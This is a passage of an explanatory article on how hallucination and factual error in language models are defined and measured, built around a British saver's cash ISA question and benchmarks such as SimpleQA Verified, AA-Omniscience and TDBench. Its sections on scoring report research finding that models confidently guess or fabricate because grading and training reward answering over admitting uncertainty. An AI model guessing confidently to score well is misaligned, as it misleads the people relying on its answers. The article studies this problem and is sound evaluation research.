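# Measuring hallucination and factual error in language models: answers that depend on dates, numbers, sources and rules

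## What counts as a hallucination, and what as a factual error?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They produce dates, sums of money, citations and legal rules just as fluently whether or not the content is right, and people commonly call the resulting mistakes hallucinations. Researchers count these mistakes with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a procedure for marking the answers. The count depends on how researchers define a mistake, and they have used several incompatible definitions.

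An ordinary question shows most of the difficulty. In December 2026 a 40-year-old in Britain asks a chatbot how much she may pay into a cash ISA in the next tax year. An ISA (Individual Savings Account) is a British account whose interest and gains are tax-free. The answer is £20,000. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, had planned to cut the limit to £12,000 for people under 65 from April 2027. On 28 October, *Chancellor announces cash Isa U-turn, but hikes savings tax further* (Wilson, 2026) reported that her successor, John Healey, had abandoned the cut. *HMRC drops under-65 cash Isa cut* (Financial News, 2026) reports that HMRC, the tax authority, has since confirmed that the cut will not go ahead.

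A chatbot can get this wrong in at least four ways. It can answer £12,000, which was the best available answer until late October and has been wrong since. It can answer £20,500, which is within 3 per cent of the truth but would put the saver over a legal limit. It can give the right figure but cite Tomlinson's column of 31 August 2026, *Am I old enough to avoid the new cash Isa limit?* The column exists, but it is about the lower limit the government was still planning then, so it does not support the figure. Or the chatbot can answer £20,000, without conditions, to someone who also plans to put £15,000 into a stocks and shares ISA that year. The government's guide, *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)*, states that all of a person's ISAs share one allowance, so she can put only £5,000 into her cash ISA.

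### The world and the document

A factual error is a statement that is false when checked against the world. A hallucination, in the broadest sense, is content that a model states as fact without support in its training data, in the documents it received or in the world. The two often overlap, but a statement can be a factual error without being a hallucination when a document is wrong, which happens even with reputable sources. For example, an ISA guide from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) dates the £12,000 cap from April 2026, a year earlier than Reeves had planned. A model told to rely only on that guide could make a statement about what a 40-year-old may save in the 2026–27 tax year that is faithful to the guide but false.

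| Statement | Agrees with the guide? | True in the world? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most £20,000 across all ISAs | Yes | Yes | No error of either sort |
| At most £12,000 in a cash ISA | Yes | No | Factual error, though faithful to the document |
| At most £20,000 in a cash ISA | No | Yes | True, but a hallucination relative to the document |
| At most £15,000 in a cash ISA | No | No | Factual error and hallucination |

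Checking against the guide would give the opposite result from checking against tax law, both for the £12,000 statement and for the statement that the whole £20,000 may go into a cash ISA.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to include plain falsehoods, and much of the recent literature uses it that way. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content", and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes it as fluent,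 coherent text that lacks grounding in accurate information. Under either description, hallucination and factual error are nearly the same thing. The definition in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), unfaithful information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable", could also include a true statement that nobody can trace to a source.

### Two attempts to tidy up the term

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue strongly against merging hallucination with factual error in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They define factuality as correctness against an established outside source, and hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to in training or in its input. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input or lacks support in it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and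 the input can neither confirm nor refute it.

Their examples mostly concern the Summer Olympics. In one, a user asks in December 2024 when the latest Games took place. The model has a knowledge cutoff of September 2023, meaning that its training data contain little or nothing from after that date, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games in summer 2024, but it agrees with everything the model could have learned, so Bang and colleagues count it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. If the model had named Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, the answer would be an extrinsic hallucination. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to that document. The model answers Paris, which is true but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the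 document. By the same reasoning, a model with a cutoff in the summer of 2026 that tells the saver £12,000 has made a factual error without hallucinating.

Distinguishing hallucinations from factual errors matters in practice because they can need different remedies. Abstention (declining to answer or admitting ignorance) prevents hallucinations but doesn't give a model any new facts. Providing extra documents can correct an outdated answer. A single score for both problems gives a developer little idea which remedy to try.

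This definition is hard to apply, though, because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data and so cannot check directly whether an answer agrees with it. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume is in the training data of most advanced models, and by asking about things that do not exist, such as a fictitious Hong Kong bookshop named Storyhouse, so that any confident description must be invented. The questions about invented subjects test what the definition describes. The Wikipedia questions are harder to distinguish from an ordinary factuality test, because Wikipedia, which stands in for the training data, is also a standard reference work about the world. The definition also excludes any statement that some part of the training data supports, so a chatbot that repeats a widespread myth is not hallucinating in this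 sense.

Liu and colleagues take a different route and propose one definition with adjustable parts. The evaluator first fixes a reference world *W*, which settles what is true for the task at hand. Next comes a view *V*, the part of that world that the model can see, and then a conflict policy *P*, a rule for which source wins when sources disagree. The evaluator breaks the model's answer *y* to a prompt *x* into its separate factual claims, *C*(*y*), and a truth function *T* labels each claim true, false or unknown. Then:

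*y* contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *C*(*y*).

In their opening example, a model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. The answer contains a hallucination if the reference world *W* is the passage, but is correct if *W* is the real world. Similarly, in the saver's case, "£20,000 in a cash ISA" is false if *W* is the LITRG guide and true if *W* is the tax rules of December 2026.

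This definition and the one in *HalluLens* can classify outdated answers differently. For a question with no documents attached, Liu and colleagues use real-world facts as the reference and let them override the model's memory. Under that setting, "Tokyo" was a hallucination in December 2024. An evaluator could get the *HalluLens* verdict by using the training data as the reference world instead. The definition is harder to reconcile with the older usage from research on summaries, because it treats a claim that the reference world neither supports nor contradicts as unknown, and does not count unknown claims as hallucinations.

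For someone reading published figures, Liu and colleagues' scheme is probably more useful, since a claim that some method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little until the reader knows the reference world and the conflict policy. Liu and colleagues concede that both can be hard to choose. Open-ended questions have no complete reference world, so an evaluator has to settle for a bounded and dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and the choice between conflicting sources can be subjective. Their formula also doesn't fully meet their stated aim, which is to reserve the word "hallucination" for a wrong internal picture of the world and exclude cases where a model answers confidently despite its own uncertainty because training rewarded confidence. The formula covers only claims in the output, so it can't distinguish a mistaken belief from a bluff when both produce the same claim.

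### Closed-book and grounded answers

The set-up of a test usually determines which reference applies. A closed-book answer draws only on what training stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model. A grounded answer should rest on documents that the model was given or found through retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and passes the results to the model.

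*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) has separate tests for answering from memory, with a search engine and from a supplied document, because a model that summarises a document well may struggle to answer from memory, and vice versa. The closed-book questions, which models answer from memory, have answers that appear in Wikipedia. For the search questions, every model gets the same search engine, so that the test compares how well each model uses it. In the document tasks, models are instructed to answer only from the attached text, and their answers are judged against that text even if it is wrong.

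The saver's question tests different things in different settings. In a closed-book test, a model with a cutoff in the summer of 2026 has no information about the October Budget, so the best it can do is give the outdated figure or abstain. With search, the answer depends largely on whether the results include Wilson's report, Tomlinson's column or the LITRG guide, and on which of them the model relies on. A model that repeats the guide accurately will pass a grounding test but mislead the saver.

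### Correct, incorrect, not attempted

In most tests of short answers, an automated grader compares the model's answer with a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct. The grader is a language model with written marking instructions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) prints its grader's instructions in full. The benchmark's 1,000 closed-book questions are a selected and corrected subset of SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns one of three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted.

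The instructions explain the grades through the names of Barack Obama's children, with "Malia and Sasha" as the reference answer:

- **Correct** covers an answer that gives both names, even if it adds that the writer is unsure and would have to double-check.
- **Incorrect** covers "Malia, Sasha, and Susan", and also "Malia" alone. An answer that professes not to know the exact names but adds that Obama has three children is incorrect too, because the added statement contradicts the reference answer.
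- **Not attempted** covers "I don't know". It also covers an answer that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other child, and one that lists three possible pairs of names without choosing between them.

The grade depends on whether the answer commits to a claim and whether that claim contradicts the reference answer, so hedging alone doesn't decide it. The grader ignores any additional material, including corrections to the question, that doesn't contradict the reference answer.

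If the reference answer to the saver's question is £20,000, "probably £20,000, but check before April" would be graded correct, "£12,000" incorrect, and "that depends on the Budget, so look at the government's website" not attempted. The outdated £12,000 and an invented £15,000 would both be graded incorrect, so the grades can't be used to tell whether a wrong answer was a hallucination in the sense of *HalluLens*. They count factual errors, and do so reliably only if the reference answer is true. How heavily to penalise a wrong guess compared with an abstention is a separate choice about scoring.

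### Why benchmarks preferred short questions

Benchmark builders have favoured questions that make this comparison easy. Haas and colleagues point out that automated graders can check short answers easily and reliably. Cheng and colleagues require each closed-book question to ask for a single fact, have only one right answer and make clear what kind of answer is needed. The answer should be something short, such as a name or a number, but not a yes or no, which could be right by chance. The fact must also be permanent or have its date stated in the question, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" For the search questions, three human raters check whether each answer is correct, unique and unlikely to change in the next five years, and a question is kept only if all three approve it on every count.

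These conditions are sensible for a test that has to give the same result next year, but the saver's question doesn't meet most of them. A benchmark builder would have to rewrite it, perhaps as "What was the most that an adult in the UK could pay into ISAs in the 2026–27 tax year?", with £20,000 as the reference answer. The October Budget no longer matters, because the answer for that year was the same before and after it. The new question also leaves out her age and the £15,000 she plans to invest elsewhere. An answer of "£20,000" would get full marks even if it cited no source or an irrelevant one. A statutory limit is also easy to grade because it is an exact number, whereas estimates of a city's population or a museum's visitor count vary, and a reasonable person might accept any of them. If the reply also misstated the Lifetime ISA limit, which is £4,000, the grader would miss the error,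 because catching it requires splitting the reply into separate claims and checking each one.

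## What should a wrong guess cost, compared with "I don't know"?

To turn counts of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers into a score, someone has to decide how to combine them, and in particular whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer. For the saver, a wrong answer is usually worse, because "£20,500" could take her over a legal limit, whereas after "I don't know" she would look the figure up. Many benchmarks give both replies zero.

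### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

Much of the evidence comes from these two benchmarks. The original SimpleQA has 4,326 questions from human workers, and OpenAI picked ones that were difficult for its model GPT-4. Many are obscure, such as when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born, or which drummer opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004. Haas and colleagues found wrong reference answers and much repetition, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

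They kept one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' crawlers. They then balanced the topics and answer types and checked the remaining reference answers. This left 1,073 questions. The test became easier because fewer right answers were marked wrong due to errors in the answer key. To restore the difficulty, they discarded questions that all the leading models of the time answered correctly, which left 1,000.

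At several steps they favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. That is probably one reason GPT-4o and two later Claude models scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new set than on the old one.

### Five scores from the same answers

Suppose a test has *N* questions. A model answers *c* correctly, *i* incorrectly and *p* partly correctly, and leaves *a* unattempted. SimpleQA Verified has no grade for partly correct answers, so *p* is zero on that test.

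In the 2025 results of Haas and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 34.4% of the questions correctly and 62.6% wrongly, and declined 3.0%. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% correctly and 16.3% wrongly, and declined 64.5%. Five common measures turn these counts into very different comparisons:

| Measure | Formula | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Accuracy given attempted | *c* / (*c* + *i*) | 34.4 / 97.0 = 35.5% | 19.2 / 35.5 = 54.1% |
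| F1 | harmonic mean of the two rows above | 34.9 | 28.3 |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N* | −28.2 | +2.9 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | *i* / (*i* + *p* + *a*) | 62.6 / 65.6 = 95% | 16.3 / 80.8 = 20% |

GPT-4o scores better on accuracy and F1, and Claude Opus 4 scores better on the other three measures. Per thousand questions, GPT-4o gave 152 more right answers and 463 more wrong ones, so the choice between them depends on how many extra wrong answers a user would accept for one more right one. Among all thirteen models, Claude Opus 4 ranks seventh on F1, fourth on net score and first on hallucination rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best F1 (55.6) and net score (+11.7), but its hallucination rate is about 98%. It declined only 1.1% of the questions, so when it didn't give a right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one.

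F1, the headline figure for SimpleQA Verified, discourages guessing only weakly. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions, which simplifies to 2*c* / (*N* + *c* + *i*) for *N* questions, *c* correct answers and *i* incorrect ones. Each extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F1, so models with lower scores benefit from guessing at lower confidence. The threshold is about 17% for GPT-4o and about 14% for Claude Opus 4.

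### The incentive to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, which is close to what this reference calls a factual error.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. In a simplified mathematical setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model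 to abstain, so they do not conclude that hallucinations are inevitable.

The rest of the explanation is about why later training has not done so. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess with probability *q* of being right therefore earns *q* points on average, so any guess with some chance of success scores better than abstaining, even a randomly guessed birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

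Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests out of 10, but "I don't know" might still get only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would do little while the main benchmarks still favoured guessing.

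This argument about incentives doesn't measure how much of the problem benchmarks cause. OpenAI's own summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The evidence about training is more direct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards, often makes the model's confidence less accurate when the reward depends only on correctness, and can increase wrong answers on other kinds of task. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewards favouring long, confident replies also push a model towards detailed fabrications.

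### Setting a penalty

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model how many. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*. A guess with probability *q* of being right then earns, on average,

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *L*.

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). Call that threshold *t*. Turning the equation round gives the penalty that produces any chosen threshold:

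*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2.) Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a model is 70% confident that the saver's limit is £20,000. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so the model should answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, so the model should abstain, even though its knowledge is the same.

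The formula also shows that the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 depends on the penalty. GPT-4o leads as long as the penalty for an error is less than about a third of the credit for a correct answer, which corresponds to a threshold of about 25%. Above that, Claude Opus 4 leads. At a penalty of 3, all thirteen models in the SimpleQA Verified results would score below zero, and a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat them. That comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody had told the models the penalty.

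This is why Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question. They accept that the ideal penalty would match the real harm of a mistake, but that harm varies with the task and the user, and developers would struggle to agree on it. Even a somewhat arbitrary penalty can be fair if it is stated, because every model can adjust to it.

### What happens when models know the penalty

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is a later version of the argument. It includes an experiment on the original 4,326 SimpleQA questions that tests whether a simple method for reducing hallucinations would look worthwhile under different scoring rules. In this method, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it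 abstains.

They ran the test with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. The rule gave partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing wrong answers. This creates the same incentive, with half credit for "I don't know" equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The figures below are scores out of 100, first without the rule and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told that only correct answers count | Net score, told that abstaining earns half credit |
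|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When no rule was stated, the method reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the method helped every time. The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks because the method was different there. Only correct answers counted, so the model had no reason to abstain and instead chose the better of its two answers.

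Stating the rule in the prompt helped even without the method. It raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

Accuracy can mix up knowledge with willingness to guess, as a comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows. With no rule stated, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Judged by accuracy, o4-mini looks more knowledgeable, but when Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

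The main weakness of the proposal is that real users almost never state a confidence threshold. The saver will not tell a chatbot that a wrong ISA limit is three times as bad for her as a right one is good, and a model that adjusts well to explicit penalties may still answer in a way that doesn't suit her needs. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that three grades provide no category for a useful reply such as "I would guess £20,000".

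Damani and colleagues address that last problem during training. Their model states its confidence with each answer, and its reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 points on average if it states 70% and 0.30 if it claims certainty, so accurate confidence earns the highest reward. Damani and colleagues report improvements in both accuracy and confidence estimates.

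Another response has been to discourage abstention altogether, as the research group Epoch AI did in August, according to its page on SimpleQA Verified (2026). Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so a ranking by accuracy partly reflected how cautious each model was. Epoch AI now tells every model, "This is a guessing game, not a test", and asks for a single best guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. This is in effect Kalai and colleagues' stated rule with no penalty for wrong answers. It gives a cleaner measure of what models know, but it can't show whether they would abstain when they should.

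### AA-Omniscience

The best-known benchmark with a fixed penalty is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and humans reviewed them. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the size of the penalty. The grader can mark an answer partly correct, such as 25 when the reference answer is 24.8.

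The main result is the net score, in which an error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, so the break-even confidence is 50%. Only three of the 36 models at launch scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest that a later version might halve the penalty, which would lower the break-even confidence to about 33%. However, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

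It is debatable whether a penalty of 1 suits other tasks. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail can be useful elsewhere, such as when writing code. Kalai and colleagues, however, want to add stated penalties to coding benchmarks too. Artificial Analysis' argument is reasonable when a programmer can run the code and easily discard it if it fails, but weaker when nobody will check it.

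### High scores and low hallucination rates in 2026

Models have improved greatly since then. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, so it declined or answered partly correctly on about 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 / 21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%.

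Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 57% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all its answers. For the same number of errors, a model that gets more questions right therefore has a higher rate. A model that got 12% of the questions wrong, as Claude Fable 5.2 did, but only 10% right would have a rate of 12 / 90, or 13%, despite being far less useful.

A model can therefore have a low rate while knowing very little. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the board, 8%. Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models generally know less, so it probably declines most questions. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and a rate of 81%. Those figures imply net scores of about −6 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −10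 for GPT-5, so the smaller model scored slightly higher by declining more often, despite knowing less.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% hallucination rate does reflect a real advantage, because it means the model got at most 4% of all the questions wrong, a third of Claude Fable 5.2's share. But it also got fewer questions right. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 have the highest net scores, at 67, 65 and 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can't be above 64. Given its 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy can therefore be at most about 65%.

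The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred, and had previously declined that question, its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The extra correct answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for hallucination, so the model's index score would fall, although its net score would rise.

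Scores from the original version and from v1.1, released in October 2026, are not comparable. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which cut the set from 6,000 to 3,000. Suppose a model had 3,600 right, 1,200 wrong and 1,200 unattempted on the old set, for a net score of 40. If the deleted half included 2,600 of its right answers, 200 of its errors and 200 of its abstentions, it would be left with 1,000 of each. Its accuracy would fall from 60% to 33% and its net score from 40 to 0, though none of its answers had changed. An older leaderboard from Artificial Analysis has Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place with 33. The gap between that score and Claude Fable 5.2's 67 probably understates the progress made, since most models score lower on the new set.

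### How the laboratories report abstention

The large developers have no common practice. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but the spec doesn't quantify the gaps. Anthropic used the net score in its 2026 system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 used plain accuracy as its headline figure for SimpleQA, which the test's designers did not intend.

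In the *Nature* experiment, with no scoring rule in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 71% and a net score of 43, so it got about 28% of the questions wrong and declined only about 1%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 37% and a net score of 7, so it got about 30% wrong and declined about 33%. Accuracy alone doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro almost never declined to answer, and the hallucination rates, about 97% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, don't show that the two models gave nearly the same number of wrong answers. If a developer published the counts of correct, wrong and declined answers, readers could work out the score for whatever penalty fits their own use.

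## How is an answer graded when the truth depends on the date?

In December 2026 the saver asks what she may pay into a cash ISA "in the next tax year", which starts in April 2027. A model that assumes it is still December 2025 will instead give the limit for the year starting in April 2026. Its answer, £20,000, is right only because the limit is the same in both years. If the government had gone ahead with its cut, the same mistake would have made the answer wrong.

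Dates can affect a question in four ways, and a grader needs different information for each.

| Case | Example | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is a date | When did Willem-Alexander become King of the Netherlands? (30 April 2013) | The date, and how precise the answer must be |
| The fact changes over time | Which country has the most people? (China until recently, now India) | The day the model answered, and what was true that day |
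| The question fixes a past date | Who was president of Brazil in December 2018? (Michel Temer) | A record of when each fact began and stopped being true |
| The model must know today's date | What is the limit for the next tax year? | The date in the model's prompt, or the day the user asked |

The answer to the saver's question depends on a rule that can change and on today's date. A grader also has to know when the model replied, because £12,000 was a reasonable answer until late October.

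### Day, month or year

When the answer is a date, someone has to decide how exact it must be. If the reference answer is 30 April 2013, then "2013" is right to the year and "April 2013" is right to the month. A grader that matches only the year and month would reject "1 May 2013", which is one day off, and accept "1 April 2013", which is 29 days off.

*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TDBench, a benchmark in which the required precision of a date depends on the subject. For films and series on Netflix, only the year has to match. One question asks who directed the latest version of *Miracle in Cell No. 7*, which the benchmark dates to October 2019. The model Mixtral gave January 2019 and got credit for the date, although it was nine months off. GPT-3.5 gave January 2020,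 which was only three months off, but got no credit for the date because the year was wrong.

Grading is fairer when the question states the required precision, such as whether a year is enough. The grader still has to recognise the same date in different forms. Kim and colleagues found that their automated grader sometimes failed to match "April 1993" with a reference date of 28 April 1993.

### Why most benchmarks avoid changing facts

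Unlike a fixed date, the answer to "Who is the Chancellor?" needs updating. This is the main reason most benchmarks include only permanent or dated facts, but questions about these facts can't show whether a model's knowledge is up to date.

Some researchers accepted the extra work. RealTime QA, published in 2023, used questions that people picked by hand from each week's news. Kim and colleagues note that its updates have stopped because they cost too much. FreshQA, also published in 2023, relied on human writers.

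### TDBench

Kim and colleagues tried to remove most of this labour by starting from temporal databases, which are tables where every row has a start date and an end date. One of their tables lists countries, roles, the people who held them and their terms of office. Software turns the table into questions in three steps:

1. **Choose what to ask.** At any moment, a country and a role determine one name: Brazil has only one president at a time, though the person changes. Database designers call this a temporal functional dependency. It means that the country and role can go in the question and the name can be the answer.
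2. **Add a condition about time.** The software picks a random period and one of 13 possible relations between two periods, such as one ending before the other begins. This produces a database query, for example for the Brazilian president whose term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. For questions about the present, the condition is that the row has no end date.
3. **Write the question and find the answer.** GPT-4o turns the query into ordinary English. The answer comes from running the query on the database: Michel Temer, whose term ended on 1 January 2019.

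When a new president takes office, someone updates the table and the software generates new questions. The software can also join the table of leaders to a table of Olympic Games to generate questions such as who was president of the host country during the 7th Winter Olympics. The model has to work out that these were the 1956 Games in Italy, and then that Giovanni Gronchi was president.

The method still makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues checked 130 generated questions and found that 91.5% matched their queries. One of their printed examples asks for the emperor of Japan whose reign began before October 2019 and ended after 26 August 2024, and wrongly gives the answer as Akihito, even though it lists his reign as ending on 1 May 2019.

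### Right answer, wrong date

TDBench's other new feature is that it grades the dates in a model's explanation as well as the answer. In one example, a model correctly names the current monarch of Sweden but invents the date his reign began, and ordinary grading would give the response full marks.

The database query determines which dates a model needs. To find a president whose term ended before a certain day, it needs the end date. To find one whose whole term fell within a period, it needs both. For a question *q* that requires a set of dates *f*(*q*), the time accuracy is

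*T*(*q*) = (number of dates in *f*(*q*) that the reply gives correctly) / (number of dates in *f*(*q*)).

Suppose the correct answer to a question is Johannes Rau, and the reply must also give both dates of his term as president of Germany, which ran from 1 July 1999 to 30 June 2004. A reply that names him and gives the right start date but the wrong end date has a time accuracy of 50%. A stricter measure counts a reply as correct only if the answer and all the required dates are right, so this reply would score zero.

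Kim and colleagues tested eight models on questions about the present, such as who now leads a country. These are the average results, with the last column worked out from the other two:

| Source of questions | Right answer | Right answer and right date | Share of right answers without the right date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 56.9% | 35.2% | 38% |
| Laws on same-sex couples | 83.5% | 40.7% | 51% |
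| Carbon taxes | 48.2% | 23.1% | 52% |
| UNESCO heritage | 60.7% | 28.6% | 53% |
| Netflix | 28.6% | 22.4% | 22% |

Models gave the right answer with a wrong or missing date in 21.7% of all replies to the Wikipedia questions and 42.8% of all replies to the questions about laws. The type of question probably explains part of the difference. The example questions on laws, carbon taxes and heritage have only two possible answers, such as legal or illegal, so a model can often guess the right one, but the year a law changed is much harder to guess.

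A missing date counts as an error here, though the prompt did ask for one. The automated grader that checked the dates was right about 91% of the time. All eight models are from 2022 to 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake.

Kim and colleagues also added the date check to DyKnow, an older benchmark that sorts answers into correct, outdated and incorrect. Human annotators agreed with 67% of the "correct" labels from DyKnow's original method and 98% of those made with the date check. Part of that gain comes from the design of the comparison, in which a reply counted as correct only if its date was right.

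Some questions in TDBench have no answer. For example, no US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001, but when asked whose did, some models answer Bill Clinton, whose term ended on that date. Even when given the relevant table rows, GPT-4o identified 62% of such questions as unanswerable, and Mixtral only 8%.

Retrieval does not reliably fix errors about dates either. For the question about the 1956 Winter Olympics, the search software fetched a passage about the 1964 Games. With Wikipedia passages added, GPT-4o's score on the Olympic questions rose from 79% to 90%, but GPT-4's fell from 67% to 35%.

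### When the reference answer goes out of date

Many benchmarks include facts that change, despite the usual rules against them, and nobody updates the answers. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), Jiang, Chang and colleagues examined five popular benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. The newest, SelfAware, includes a question about which country has the largest population, with China as the reference answer. A model that answers India, which is now correct, is marked wrong.

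They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers change over time. They then searched Wikipedia and the web for the answers as of July 2025 and compared these with the reference answers and eight models' replies. An invented example illustrates their three measures.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 time-sensitive questions, and 40 of the reference answers are out of date. A model gives the current answer to 30 of the 60 questions whose references are still correct. On the other 40, it gives the current answer to 20, the old answer to 8 and some other wrong answer to 12.

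- The **dataset drift score** is the share of reference answers that are out of date: 40%.
- The **evaluation misleading rate** is the share of questions where the model gives the current answer but the outdated reference makes it count as wrong: 20%.
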